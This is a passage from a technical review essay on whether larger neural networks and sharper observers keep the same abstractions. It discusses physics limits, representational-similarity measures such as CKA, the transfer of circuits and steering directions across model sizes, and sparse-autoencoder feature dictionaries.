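Physics supports this only in part. Features do appear one by one in the bottleneck results, but any weighted sum of two conserved quantities is also conserved. A sealed gas conserves both its energy and its number of molecules, so an observer who compares many such boxes and can keep only one number for each could track either quantity or any mixture of the two. Conservation alone doesn't favour the pure quantities over the mixtures. Observers who can keep two numbers don't have this problem, because any two different mixtures determine both the energy and the number of molecules.

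Wentworth's second reply is that an observer needs natural abstractions to reason correctly without a lot of computation. It can always get correct results by reasoning at the lower level without them, but this takes a lot of computation, as in a full quantum simulation. It can also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, which may take little computation but gives wrong answers.

The strength of this reply depends on how fast the resources needed for an exact description grow as the system gets larger. An exact description of *n* quantum particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so a computer with a thousand times more memory can handle only about ten more particles. An observer of such a system still needs abstractions even after a huge increase in capacity. In the essay's pixel game, however, an observer with modestly more memory can do without the abstraction.

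The essay's argument about the senses also doesn't show that a stronger observer would lose an abstraction. Taking away a sense makes the signal coarser, so the argument can only show that a weaker observer lacks one. The colour camera still records everything that the black-and-white camera does, and an observer with enough memory can keep the old distinctions and add "blue".

### Where one theory gives way to another

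In a more recent critique, a writer trained in theoretical physics and philosophy of physics argues that physics is a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale. The limits that connect these theories are often *singular*, meaning that behaviour near the limit differs in kind from behaviour at the limit.

Wave optics, for example, should turn into ray optics as the wavelength of light shrinks to zero. But where rays crowd together into a bright line, called a caustic, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while real light has finite brightness and forms fine fringes. According to the critique, which follows the philosopher Robert Batterman, explaining the fringes takes ideas from both theories. Quantum mechanics has a similar problem. As a system approaches the classical limit, interference turns into faster and faster oscillations instead of fading smoothly, and these vanish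 only when someone averages over them.

The critique concludes that concepts learned at one scale may not carry over to another. A system trained only on quantum simulations, or only on data about the large-scale structure of the universe, might form concepts with no counterpart among everyday objects. The critique reports no experiment that tests this conjecture.

The old variables can survive a singular limit. Averaging the wave intensity over the fringes recovers the brightness that ray optics predicts, except close to the caustic. Someone who knows the wave theory can therefore reconstruct the ray description wherever it is accurate. At the caustic the ray description is wrong, and Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't apply there because it assumes that both observers make the same predictions.

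Falling objects show how a variable can be stable within one regime and fail outside it. Galileo's law gives every falling object the same constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth, so the two laws strictly contradict each other. Yet between the ground and the top of a 100-metre tower, the acceleration changes by only 0.003%. At a height of 400 kilometres it is 11% lower than on the ground, and at the distance of the Moon it is about 1/3,600 of its ground value. An observer who stays near the ground can therefore keep using the constant for most purposes, even with better instruments, but would need a different variable on a trip to the Moon.

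Another objection in the critique is that thermodynamic entropy depends on how the observer divides up the possible states. In a standard example that supports this, a wall separates equal amounts of two gases at the same temperature and pressure, and our instruments can't distinguish them. When we remove the wall, we detect no change. An observer who can distinguish the gases sees them mix, calculates that the entropy has risen by one bit per molecule, and knows that a suitable membrane could have extracted useful work from the mixing. The entropy calculated without distinguishing the gases is still easy to compute, but it no longer gives the amount of work available. The total energy is the same for both observers.

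Renormalisation also involves choosing how to group the parts. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. A sensor that averages adjacent pairs reads zero everywhere and misses this regular pattern, while one that reverses the sign of every second reading before averaging detects it. Physicists choose the second method because they already know what kind of order they are looking for.

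The physical evidence therefore supports the view that sharper senses add detail but leave the old variables usable, as long as observers predict over long times or distances, can't measure every particle, and stay where the same large-scale theory works. An observer who follows individual molecules, or moves to a scale where the old theory fails, may have good reason to use other variables.

Everyday concepts are a harder case than energy, because no law of physics conserves a window or its tint. The reviewer who discussed particle 57 considered a looser requirement, that one can infer a property from its surroundings, as a thermometer measures the temperature of a whole gas through contact with a few of its molecules. One might infer much about one window from other windows. But the reviewer worried that this was circular, since we need the concept of a window to know which other objects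 to look at. He also objected that the theorem Wentworth offered at the time required infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. The later theorems on natural latents cover finite systems and allow for error, but someone still has to check whether windows and trees come close enough to meeting their conditions.

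## Measurements of whether larger neural networks represent things alike

Physicists can work out which large-scale quantities survive in a gas or a magnet, but they have no such theory for everyday concepts like trees or windows, so much of the evidence about those concepts comes from trained neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. Researchers have measured whether separately trained networks arrange the same inputs more similarly as the networks get larger.

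### Comparing two networks

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and look at how each arranges them. They can't directly compare the numbers that represent an input, because one network may use 768 and another 4,096, and the tenth number in one may not play the same role as the tenth in the other.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares distances. For each network, researchers measure how far apart the representations of every two inputs are, and then they correlate the two lists of distances. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) does much the same with similarities. It uses a table K for each network, whose entry K(i,j) is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j after subtracting the average representation. The score is

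CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √(Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²),

which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two tables are proportional.

To measure *neighbour overlap*, researchers list each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each of two networks, then average the share that appears in both lists. The score depends on which inputs are nearest, but not on how far away they are.

RSA and CKA are global measures, because distant pairs count as well as close ones, while neighbour overlap is local. They can disagree completely. Suppose two networks place six things along a line:

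| | Cat | Dog | Oak | Pine | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 40 | 41 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 10 | 11 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 is 100%. But the animals are near the trees in A and near the vehicles in B, and the correlation between the two lists of 15 distances is about −0.04.

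Two representations can also match closely overall but not among nearest neighbours. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulated 20 points in five groups. When the groups stayed where they were but their members swapped positions, the correlation was 0.93 over all pairs but −0.16 among nearest neighbours.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

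Early comparisons mostly covered image-recognition networks. A few studies found more similarity among powerful models than among weak ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, because successful models may all be alike while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, extended the idea to networks that process different kinds of data. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality. They tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures, giving the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. They compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. They did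 this for every pair of vision and language layers and kept the highest overlap. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

The trend is strong, but the overlap is modest. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at fixed layers on 256 captioned pictures. The typical overlap between a vision model and a language model was 9%, compared with 4% expected by chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes an early remark by Huh and colleagues that CKA, a global measure, had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind.

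Even a strong trend would not show whether large models keep the abstractions that small ones had. In the 4-by-5 grid, observers of equal capacity agree perfectly, but the abstraction changes when they have five signals instead of four. Huh and colleagues compared language models of each size with vision models, but did not measure how much of a small language model's representation remains in a large one.

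### How network size inflates the scores

Two networks with nothing in common still get a CKA score above zero, and the score rises with their width, the number of dimensions they use. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that this effect accounts for much of the apparent global convergence.

Suppose we shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA score that remains as

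√(d_A × d_B) / (m − 1),

where *m* is the number of inputs and the *d*s are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two representations. With 1,024 inputs, two representations with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 each would score about 0.39. The chance level for neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 is about 1%, whatever the size of the networks.

Depth also raises the scores when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, because more layers give more chances of a lucky match.

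Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing many times and recomputing the best match each time. They find the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and replace the raw score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* is below τ. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of test as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The models' representations increasingly matched in which things are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim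 the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues found that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold for a best match depends mainly on the layers that look most alike by chance, which are the ones with the most effective dimensions. If their chance score grows faster with model size than the real best score, the corrected score falls even though the real one rises. The table shows the effect in four families of language models. Each figure is the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over 17 vision models.

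| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In comparisons of middle layers or last layers, rather than the best-matching layers, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. Whether global structure converges is therefore still an open question.

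These trends are fragile in other ways. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Preparing the data differently can also reverse the result. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before measuring distances. With clipping, larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with vision models at the middle layers, with trends of 0.70 for CKA, a global measure, and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, a local one. Without clipping, larger models agreed less, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92.

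Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) addressed doubts about whether the trend continues in newer language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, they found that it does, provided the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between vision and language models was still well below agreement between models of the same kind.

### Agreement falls as the comparison gets finer

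*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested the hypothesis on far more data, including a million captioned pictures, and concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. The overlap between the models fell sharply when the number of neighbours was held fixed.

Shi and colleagues point out that a larger set of pictures makes the test more demanding. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 4% of 256 pictures but the closest 0.06% of 16,384, so overlap in the larger set requires the models to match on much finer distinctions. Over this range, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%, which is still about 14 times the chance level. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

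How fast the overlap falls depends on how different the two networks are. The figures below come from the slopes that Shi and colleagues measured.

| Networks compared | Change in overlap when the number of pictures doubles |
|---|---|
| Two language models that differ only in their random seed | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Chance | −50% |

A defender of natural abstractions would expect networks to keep agreeing on coarse distinctions after they stop agreeing on fine ones. But this pattern is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because unrelated errors in two networks would also change the order of close neighbours before they affected large distances.

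You, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that global relations also converge, even after correction. For each network, they joined all the inputs into a tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in such trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure is mostly the same as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

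Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, from older ones such as BERT and GPT-2 to Llama and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked all pairs of 10,000 web sentences by distance, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs. It fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in at least one model, and to about 0.31 with 2,000 neighbours. Some of this drop would occur even if the models disagreed by the same amount at every distance, because close pairs differ so little in distance that a small disagreement can reorder them.

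Wu and Khosla's finding of strong global agreement and weak local agreement is compatible with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that the local trend survives and the global one mostly doesn't. Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla measured how much agreement there is at each scale and did not test whether it grows. They also used different measures. Two models can agree on which 50 sentences are closest to a given sentence and still rank those 50 differently, which is consistent with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that models agree on neighbours but not on short distances. The models and stimuli differed too (vision and language models with captioned pictures in one study, language models with web text in the other), but these differences aren't needed to reconcile the results.

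Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences shown to one model and left the other model's sentences alone. Swapping "The president advised the doctor" for "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected the agreement between the models, so for such sentences the agreement rests largely on shared words. Changes like replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced the correlation much more, from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the word order reduced it from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.44, so the models share more than a vocabulary. But when both models received lists of made-up words, the correlation was still 0.31. Such lists describe nothing, so a good part of the agreement must come from something other than the structure of the world.

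### Models that agree when they are wrong

If networks become alike because they model the world correctly, they should be most alike on the problems they solve. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested this with 16 language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main results come from the 14 smaller models.

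The average CKA score was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the problems that fewer models solved, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The difference in CKA was about as large with the two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters included.

The pattern reversed in mathematics, where the score was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. For common sense the difference was only 0.007. The differences within the four subjects average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems together, so the overall figure may partly reflect which subjects the hard problems came from.

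Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention across the whole text when a problem is too hard for them, which makes their representations generic and therefore similar. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, though the correlation was moderate and does not establish causation. For mathematics, they suggest that few methods give the right answer, so successful models have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it.

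They also report that agreement falls sharply when models turn from reading a problem to producing an answer. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. All these measurements come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything, so the drop is between earlier and later layers, not over the course of a written answer. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the paper's score of 0.917 for deep layers.

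Untrained networks with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. Similar architectures evidently produce similar representations before any learning, and training then makes them less similar. This doesn't rule out the Platonic trend, since representations could diverge early in training and then converge as the networks become more capable. But a high score alone is not evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

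Two networks can also represent things alike without being equally capable. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to retrieve exact items from a long sequence. A network that had to compress everything it had read into 64 numbers failed 99.4% of the time. With one added layer that could look back over the whole sequence, it never failed. In their experiments, representations became more alike with scale, but the tasks a network could do depended on its type of memory.

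### Shared world or shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes shared abstractions to similar selection pressures and learning environments, so the agreement measured in today's networks could disappear in networks built or trained differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes them mainly to the structure of the world, and so predicts that agreement will survive such changes.

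Existing comparisons can't easily separate the two explanations, because most of the networks use similar architectures and learn from material that people produced. People chose what to photograph and what to mention in captions, so the pictures and captions are not independent views of the world. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories.

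A decisive experiment would vary the world, the sensors and the training separately. Researchers could simulate a world whose hidden variables they know, such as a box of gas, and train networks on it with different sensors, architectures and goals. One network might receive data on the molecules, and another only the forces on the walls. If the structure of the world drives convergence, agreement should keep rising with capability however much the networks differ. If similar architectures and goals drive it, agreement should level off sooner the more those differ. As a control, researchers could train identical networks on simulated worlds with different hidden variables. Any strong agreement would then have to come from the architecture and training.

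Shi and colleagues carried out a small part of such an experiment by training simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. In such a network, the output layer can undo any stretching of the internal representation, so the data alone can't determine how far apart the network places things. Under plain training, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any training set size. Adding a penalty on large weights, while keeping the world, architecture and task the same, made the runs agree reliably once they had about 4,000 examples.

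In a second experiment, the world being learned had more influence on the representations. Shi and colleagues used two common training objectives to learn similarities in a small artificial world. With up to 270 million examples, no pair of learners with different objectives agreed exactly on the order of all the distances between eight test inputs. With 17 billion, 94 of 96 pairs did. But the distances themselves never matched, even with a trillion examples, because each objective stretches them differently.

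Both experiments use models simple enough for exact theorems. Networks trained on synthetic images contradicted several of the predictions. For example, Shi and colleagues had expected that networks trained without the weight penalty would not reliably agree on neighbours, but with 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. We therefore can't assume that large networks depend on their training in the way these simple models do.

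### What a similarity score leaves out

When an observer's abstraction changes, the main question is whether it can still recover the old one, and a similarity score doesn't answer that. Take the numbers 0 to 11 again, and give each block of a summary its own unit in a network, which switches on when the number is in that block. The CKA scores between halves and some other summaries are:

| New summary | CKA with halves | Can the observer still recover the halves? |
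|---|---|---|
| Halves under new names | 1 | yes |
| Quarters | 0.58 | yes |
| Thirds | 0.47 | no |
| The exact number | 0.30 | yes |
| Odd/even | 0 | no |

An observer that knows the exact number has lost no information, yet it scores lower than one that has switched to thirds. A large network that scores 0.4 against a small one might have refined the small network's concepts or lost some of them. Testing for refinement requires a one-way comparison, such as trying to predict the small network's representation from the large one's and then the reverse.

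Two networks can also get a perfect similarity score when their units store different variables. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed in one unit and its temperature in another, while a second network stores their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The second representation is a rotation of the first, so all distances are the same and RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap all give perfect scores. Both networks contain the same information, but only the first stores the unmixed variables that the natural abstraction hypothesis expects, and comparing distances cannot show which network does.

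Two networks with similar representations may even respond to different things in the world. If every photograph of a dog in a test set also shows grass, a network that detects dogs and a network that detects grass will arrange the pictures alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar geometry doesn't determine what a representation is about, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

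Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant activity changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. Models may therefore share information that barely affects their answers, but a gain of three percentage points is weak evidence that they share much.

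*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a more direct test. For each word, the researchers found the direction of change in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly matched between language and vision models after a single rotation, which the researchers fitted using only some of the words. They then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to the internal activity for one region of an image in a model that handles both pictures and text. That model then reported a different object, but only in the altered region. This shows that the two models use matching directions in similar ways, which comparing distances alone could not show. However, the method needs a word or label for each direction, so it can't detect unnamed concepts that a model has formed.

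## Interpretability experiments across model sizes and dictionary sizes

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a network do, can test more directly whether a large network still has a particular concept that a small one had, which a similarity score can't show. They find a concept or mechanism in one model, then look for it in another, or transfer it and see whether it still works. But the tools they use to find concepts also have a limited size, so the researcher is a second observer whose abstractions may change with the tools' capacity.

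### The same mechanism in larger models

A *circuit* is the smallest part of a network that can do a given task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. In one task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To check a candidate circuit, they replaced the activity in the rest of the model with the activity produced by a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, which should push the model towards "John". The circuit still had to reach at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

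They did this for four simple tasks, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over a training run of 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The roles of individual components changed during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one attention head (a component that moves information between words) began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. As heads lost their roles, others took over.

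The method stayed the same. Some heads detect which name appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues found that disabling the heads responsible for a step generally did more than 50% as much damage as disabling everything that could affect that step, and more than 70% for the last group. This held in every model they checked with at least 160 million parameters. So a coarse description of the circuit carried over from small models to larger ones, but a list of its heads didn't stay correct even while a single model was being trained.

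With a share of 50%, larger models could still use routes that the small model lacks. The larger models did use a kind of head for spotting repeated words that was absent from the smallest circuit. Circuit size also correlated with model size, with coefficients between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

The tasks were so easy that all but the weakest model ended up about equally good at them, which put little pressure on the larger models to learn a different method. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

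Results from another model family are less regular. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disabled attention heads one at a time in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. The head that mattered most for the John and Mary task was in layer 23 of 24 in the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but in the first layer in the models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Recall of facts, such as the capital of France, showed a similar shift. Disabling all the heads in the first layer removed 36% of the smallest model's accuracy and more than 90% of the accuracy of the two larger ones.

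Venkatesh reads this as a sudden reorganisation between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Another explanation is that the larger models can't process text at all without their first layer. The controls disabled heads in other layers, so they don't distinguish a head that does the task from one whose output all later layers need. The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads one must disable to break factual recall in the smallest model, giving the number as 1 in a table and 8 in the text. The results do show that a researcher can't assume a component will be in the same place in the next larger model.

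### Carrying a concept between models

Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in a network's internal activity. A *probe* measures how far the activity extends along such a direction to detect whether the concept is present. *Steering* adds the direction to the activity to make the model behave as though the concept were present. To transfer a direction from one model to another, researchers run the same text through both and fit a linear map from one model's activity to the other's.

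Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They then ran a text through at least half of one model, translated the activity with the map, and finished processing the text in the other model. The table shows how much higher the second model's next-token prediction loss was than when it processed the text alone.

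| Pair | Small model starts, large one finishes | Large model starts, small one finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | +27% | +17% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | +11% | +9% |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | +39% | +8% |

This is close to the one-way comparison that a test for refinement needs. If the large model's representation refined the small one's, the right-hand column would be near zero and the left-hand column would not. The losses partly fit this pattern, most clearly for Gemma, but the right-hand column is well above zero. A linear map can't recover information that the large model stores in a more complicated form, so the remaining loss may overstate how much of the small model's information the large model lacks.

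Chen and colleagues also report that translating activity from the small model to the large one and back loses less than 1%. This result is weak evidence about the large model, because a wider space can always hold a narrower one and they trained the two maps to undo each other.

Single concepts transferred between the models with mixed success. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and reused without retraining did about as well on the larger model as one trained on the larger model itself. Steering directions that make a Gemma model answer in a particular European language transferred less evenly between the two sizes. For some languages the transferred direction worked as well as the model's own, for others it hardly worked at all, and few languages fell in between. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better.

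Chen and colleagues found a similar split between kinds of feature in the GPT-2 pair. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list whether the list is of fruit or animals, mostly transferred. Features about meaning, such as one that responds to food, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for more specific meanings. If so, a general concept such as food might carry over while a finer one has no counterpart in the small model. Features about meaning are the ones we most want to know about, and a researcher can't tell in advance which of them will transfer.

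### Why some transfers fail

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, traced many failures to the text used to fit the map. They studied 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried three kinds of direction between all 110 ordered pairs. One kind separates correct answers from wrong ones. They built it from 50 questions with known answers by averaging the difference in activity between the correct answer and the wrong ones. To answer a new question, they selected the candidate answer furthest along this direction.

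They measured success as *recovery*, the improvement from the carried direction divided by the improvement from the target model's own direction, both relative to the model's performance without any direction. A recovery of 100% means the carried direction works as well as one built in the target model, and a negative value means it makes performance worse. The table gives the average recovery on two question sets, ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and the accuracy of a probe that distinguishes positive from negative reviews.

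| Text used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Review probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% correct |
| The same, plus unlabelled examples of the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% correct |
| The same, plus similar examples from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% correct |
| School mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% correct |

The target models' own review probes were right 89.5% of the time, and random directions did about as well as guessing. A direction that affects whether a model declines a request followed the same pattern as the others. For that direction, the size difference between the two models hardly mattered once the map had suitable text.

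The mathematics explains why the text matters. Suppose the activity varies along one of its main axes by a total squared amount *v* over the texts used for fitting. The map comes from ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty λ on large coefficients. It carries a fraction

*v* / (*v* + λ)

of anything that lies along that axis. If *v* is nine times λ, 90% gets across. If the texts never vary along the axis, nothing does, however well the two models agree about the concept. The nine-domain text already contained 600 ARC questions, but without any candidate answers, so it had little variation along the direction that separates good answers from bad ones.

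Armstrong and colleagues used this argument to derive a coverage score that needs no labels from the target model. Its rank correlation with recovery was between 0.45 and 0.71, depending on the direction. They conclude that convergence is better described as agreement within the regions covered by the data used to fit a map. The finding also weakens many earlier reports of failure, because a direction may fail to transfer only because the map was fitted on the wrong text.

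Some concepts seem to become usable only in larger models. In the two smallest models, using the model's own direction changed accuracy on the ARC questions from 37% to 34% and from 45% to 49%. In the largest model, it raised accuracy from 58% to 93%.

Directions carried between models may also work less well for steering than for probing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes carried between models kept 81–91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, while carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance.

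Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering direction. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between the average activity for true and false statements did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. A probe can use any activity that correlates with the concept, including activity that the model doesn't use.

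*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest jump in model size. It studies models that write out their reasoning and often stop to recheck it. Vitenko used a single worked solution by Qwen3-1.7B to build a direction that discourages rechecking, then used linear maps to carry it into larger models of the same family, up to one with 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened the larger models' output on mathematics questions by 30–35%, with its strength tuned separately for each model. On competition problems, though, accuracy fell by 3–7 percentage points at every size. The direction suppressed useful checks as well as useless ones, so the label "needless rechecking" would have been inaccurate at every size, even though the direction transferred well.

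Other results are weaker evidence of transfer than they first appear. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a study by Agarwal carried steering directions between five models and measured how often they had an effect. The baseline was 65.7%. Carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and the models' own directions 68.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues cite another study, by Syed, in which directions carried across model families changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Without a random direction for comparison, a researcher could mistake the effect of any disturbance for a successful transfer.

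### A proposal that relies on transfer

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a policy based on these results, under which any laboratory that deploys a leading model must also release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5–5% of the large model's parameters, learn from the same data and also be trained to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could look for dangerous behaviour in the analog, develop fixes and pass them on to the laboratory. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a leading model.

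The proposal depends on large models keeping the concepts that small models have. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that small networks store several features in the same directions, that larger ones gradually give each feature its own direction, and that the feature directions are stable across sizes. They therefore expect a correction that works in a model with 1 billion parameters to steer the same concepts in one with 70 billion or more.

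Part of the support the proposal cites is weak. It cites *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), for a near one-to-one match between features in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, but that paper analysed a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The proposal's direct evidence is better, but comes mainly from small models. In one study it cites, which shares an author with the proposal, steering directions transferred from another model typically came within 5–10% of the target model's own, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that directions from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in most cases on one with 8 billion.

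Later experiments fall within the proposed size limits. Vitenko's source model has 0.7% as many parameters as the largest target, and Armstrong and colleagues transferred directions between models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, a ratio of 1.4%. Both experiments needed a fitted map, so the directions are stable only in the sense that a linear map can translate them from one model to the other. Fitting that map requires access to the large model's internal activity, so outside researchers would have to give their findings to the laboratory that has the model. The laboratory would then fit the map, choose text that covers the concept, and check the result.

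The premise is therefore too strong as stated, but there is good evidence for a weaker version, in which a linear map can transfer some concepts that people have named and that both models represent. Concepts might transfer better from an analog trained to imitate the larger model, but none of the experiments above used one. The main gap is in concepts or behaviour that only the large model has, which researchers can't find by studying the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues partly concede this when they list emergent behaviour among the risks. An analog could help people correct known problems without showing that the large model has no others.

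### How a feature dictionary works

In the experiments so far, researchers looked for concepts they had chosen in advance. To find a model's concepts without choosing them first, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. In using it, they assume that a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at a time.

The autoencoder has a *dictionary* of *M* entries, each with its own direction, where *M* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Given the activity *x* on one token, it works in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each entry,

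*f*ᵢ = max(0, *x*·*e*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the pattern that entry *i* looks for and *b*ᵢ sets its threshold. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions *d*ᵢ, weighted by these strengths, to rebuild the activity:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*_M *d*_M + a constant.

Training makes *x̂* close to *x* while keeping few entries active, either by penalizing their total strength or by allowing only the *k* strongest. A researcher then reads the text on which an entry is active and gives the entry a label, such as "legal language" or "the last comma in a list".

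The size of the dictionary limits how finely the interpreter can describe the network. It is a capacity in the sense used for other observers, because the network's activity is the same whichever dictionary the interpreter uses. If labels change with dictionary size, only the interpreter's summary has changed.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, a dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three: one mostly for the digits in such strings, one mostly for the letters, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The original entry would have been active roughly when at least one of the three was.

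*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) describe an entry that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A more specific entry for "short" encoded the first letter instead.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the network marks words that start with S by adding a direction *s* to its activity, and marks the word "short" by adding another direction *t*. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activity for "short" is *s* + *t*. There are two ways to build a dictionary that reconstructs every S-word perfectly:

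- With one entry for *s* and one for *t*, "short" activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2.
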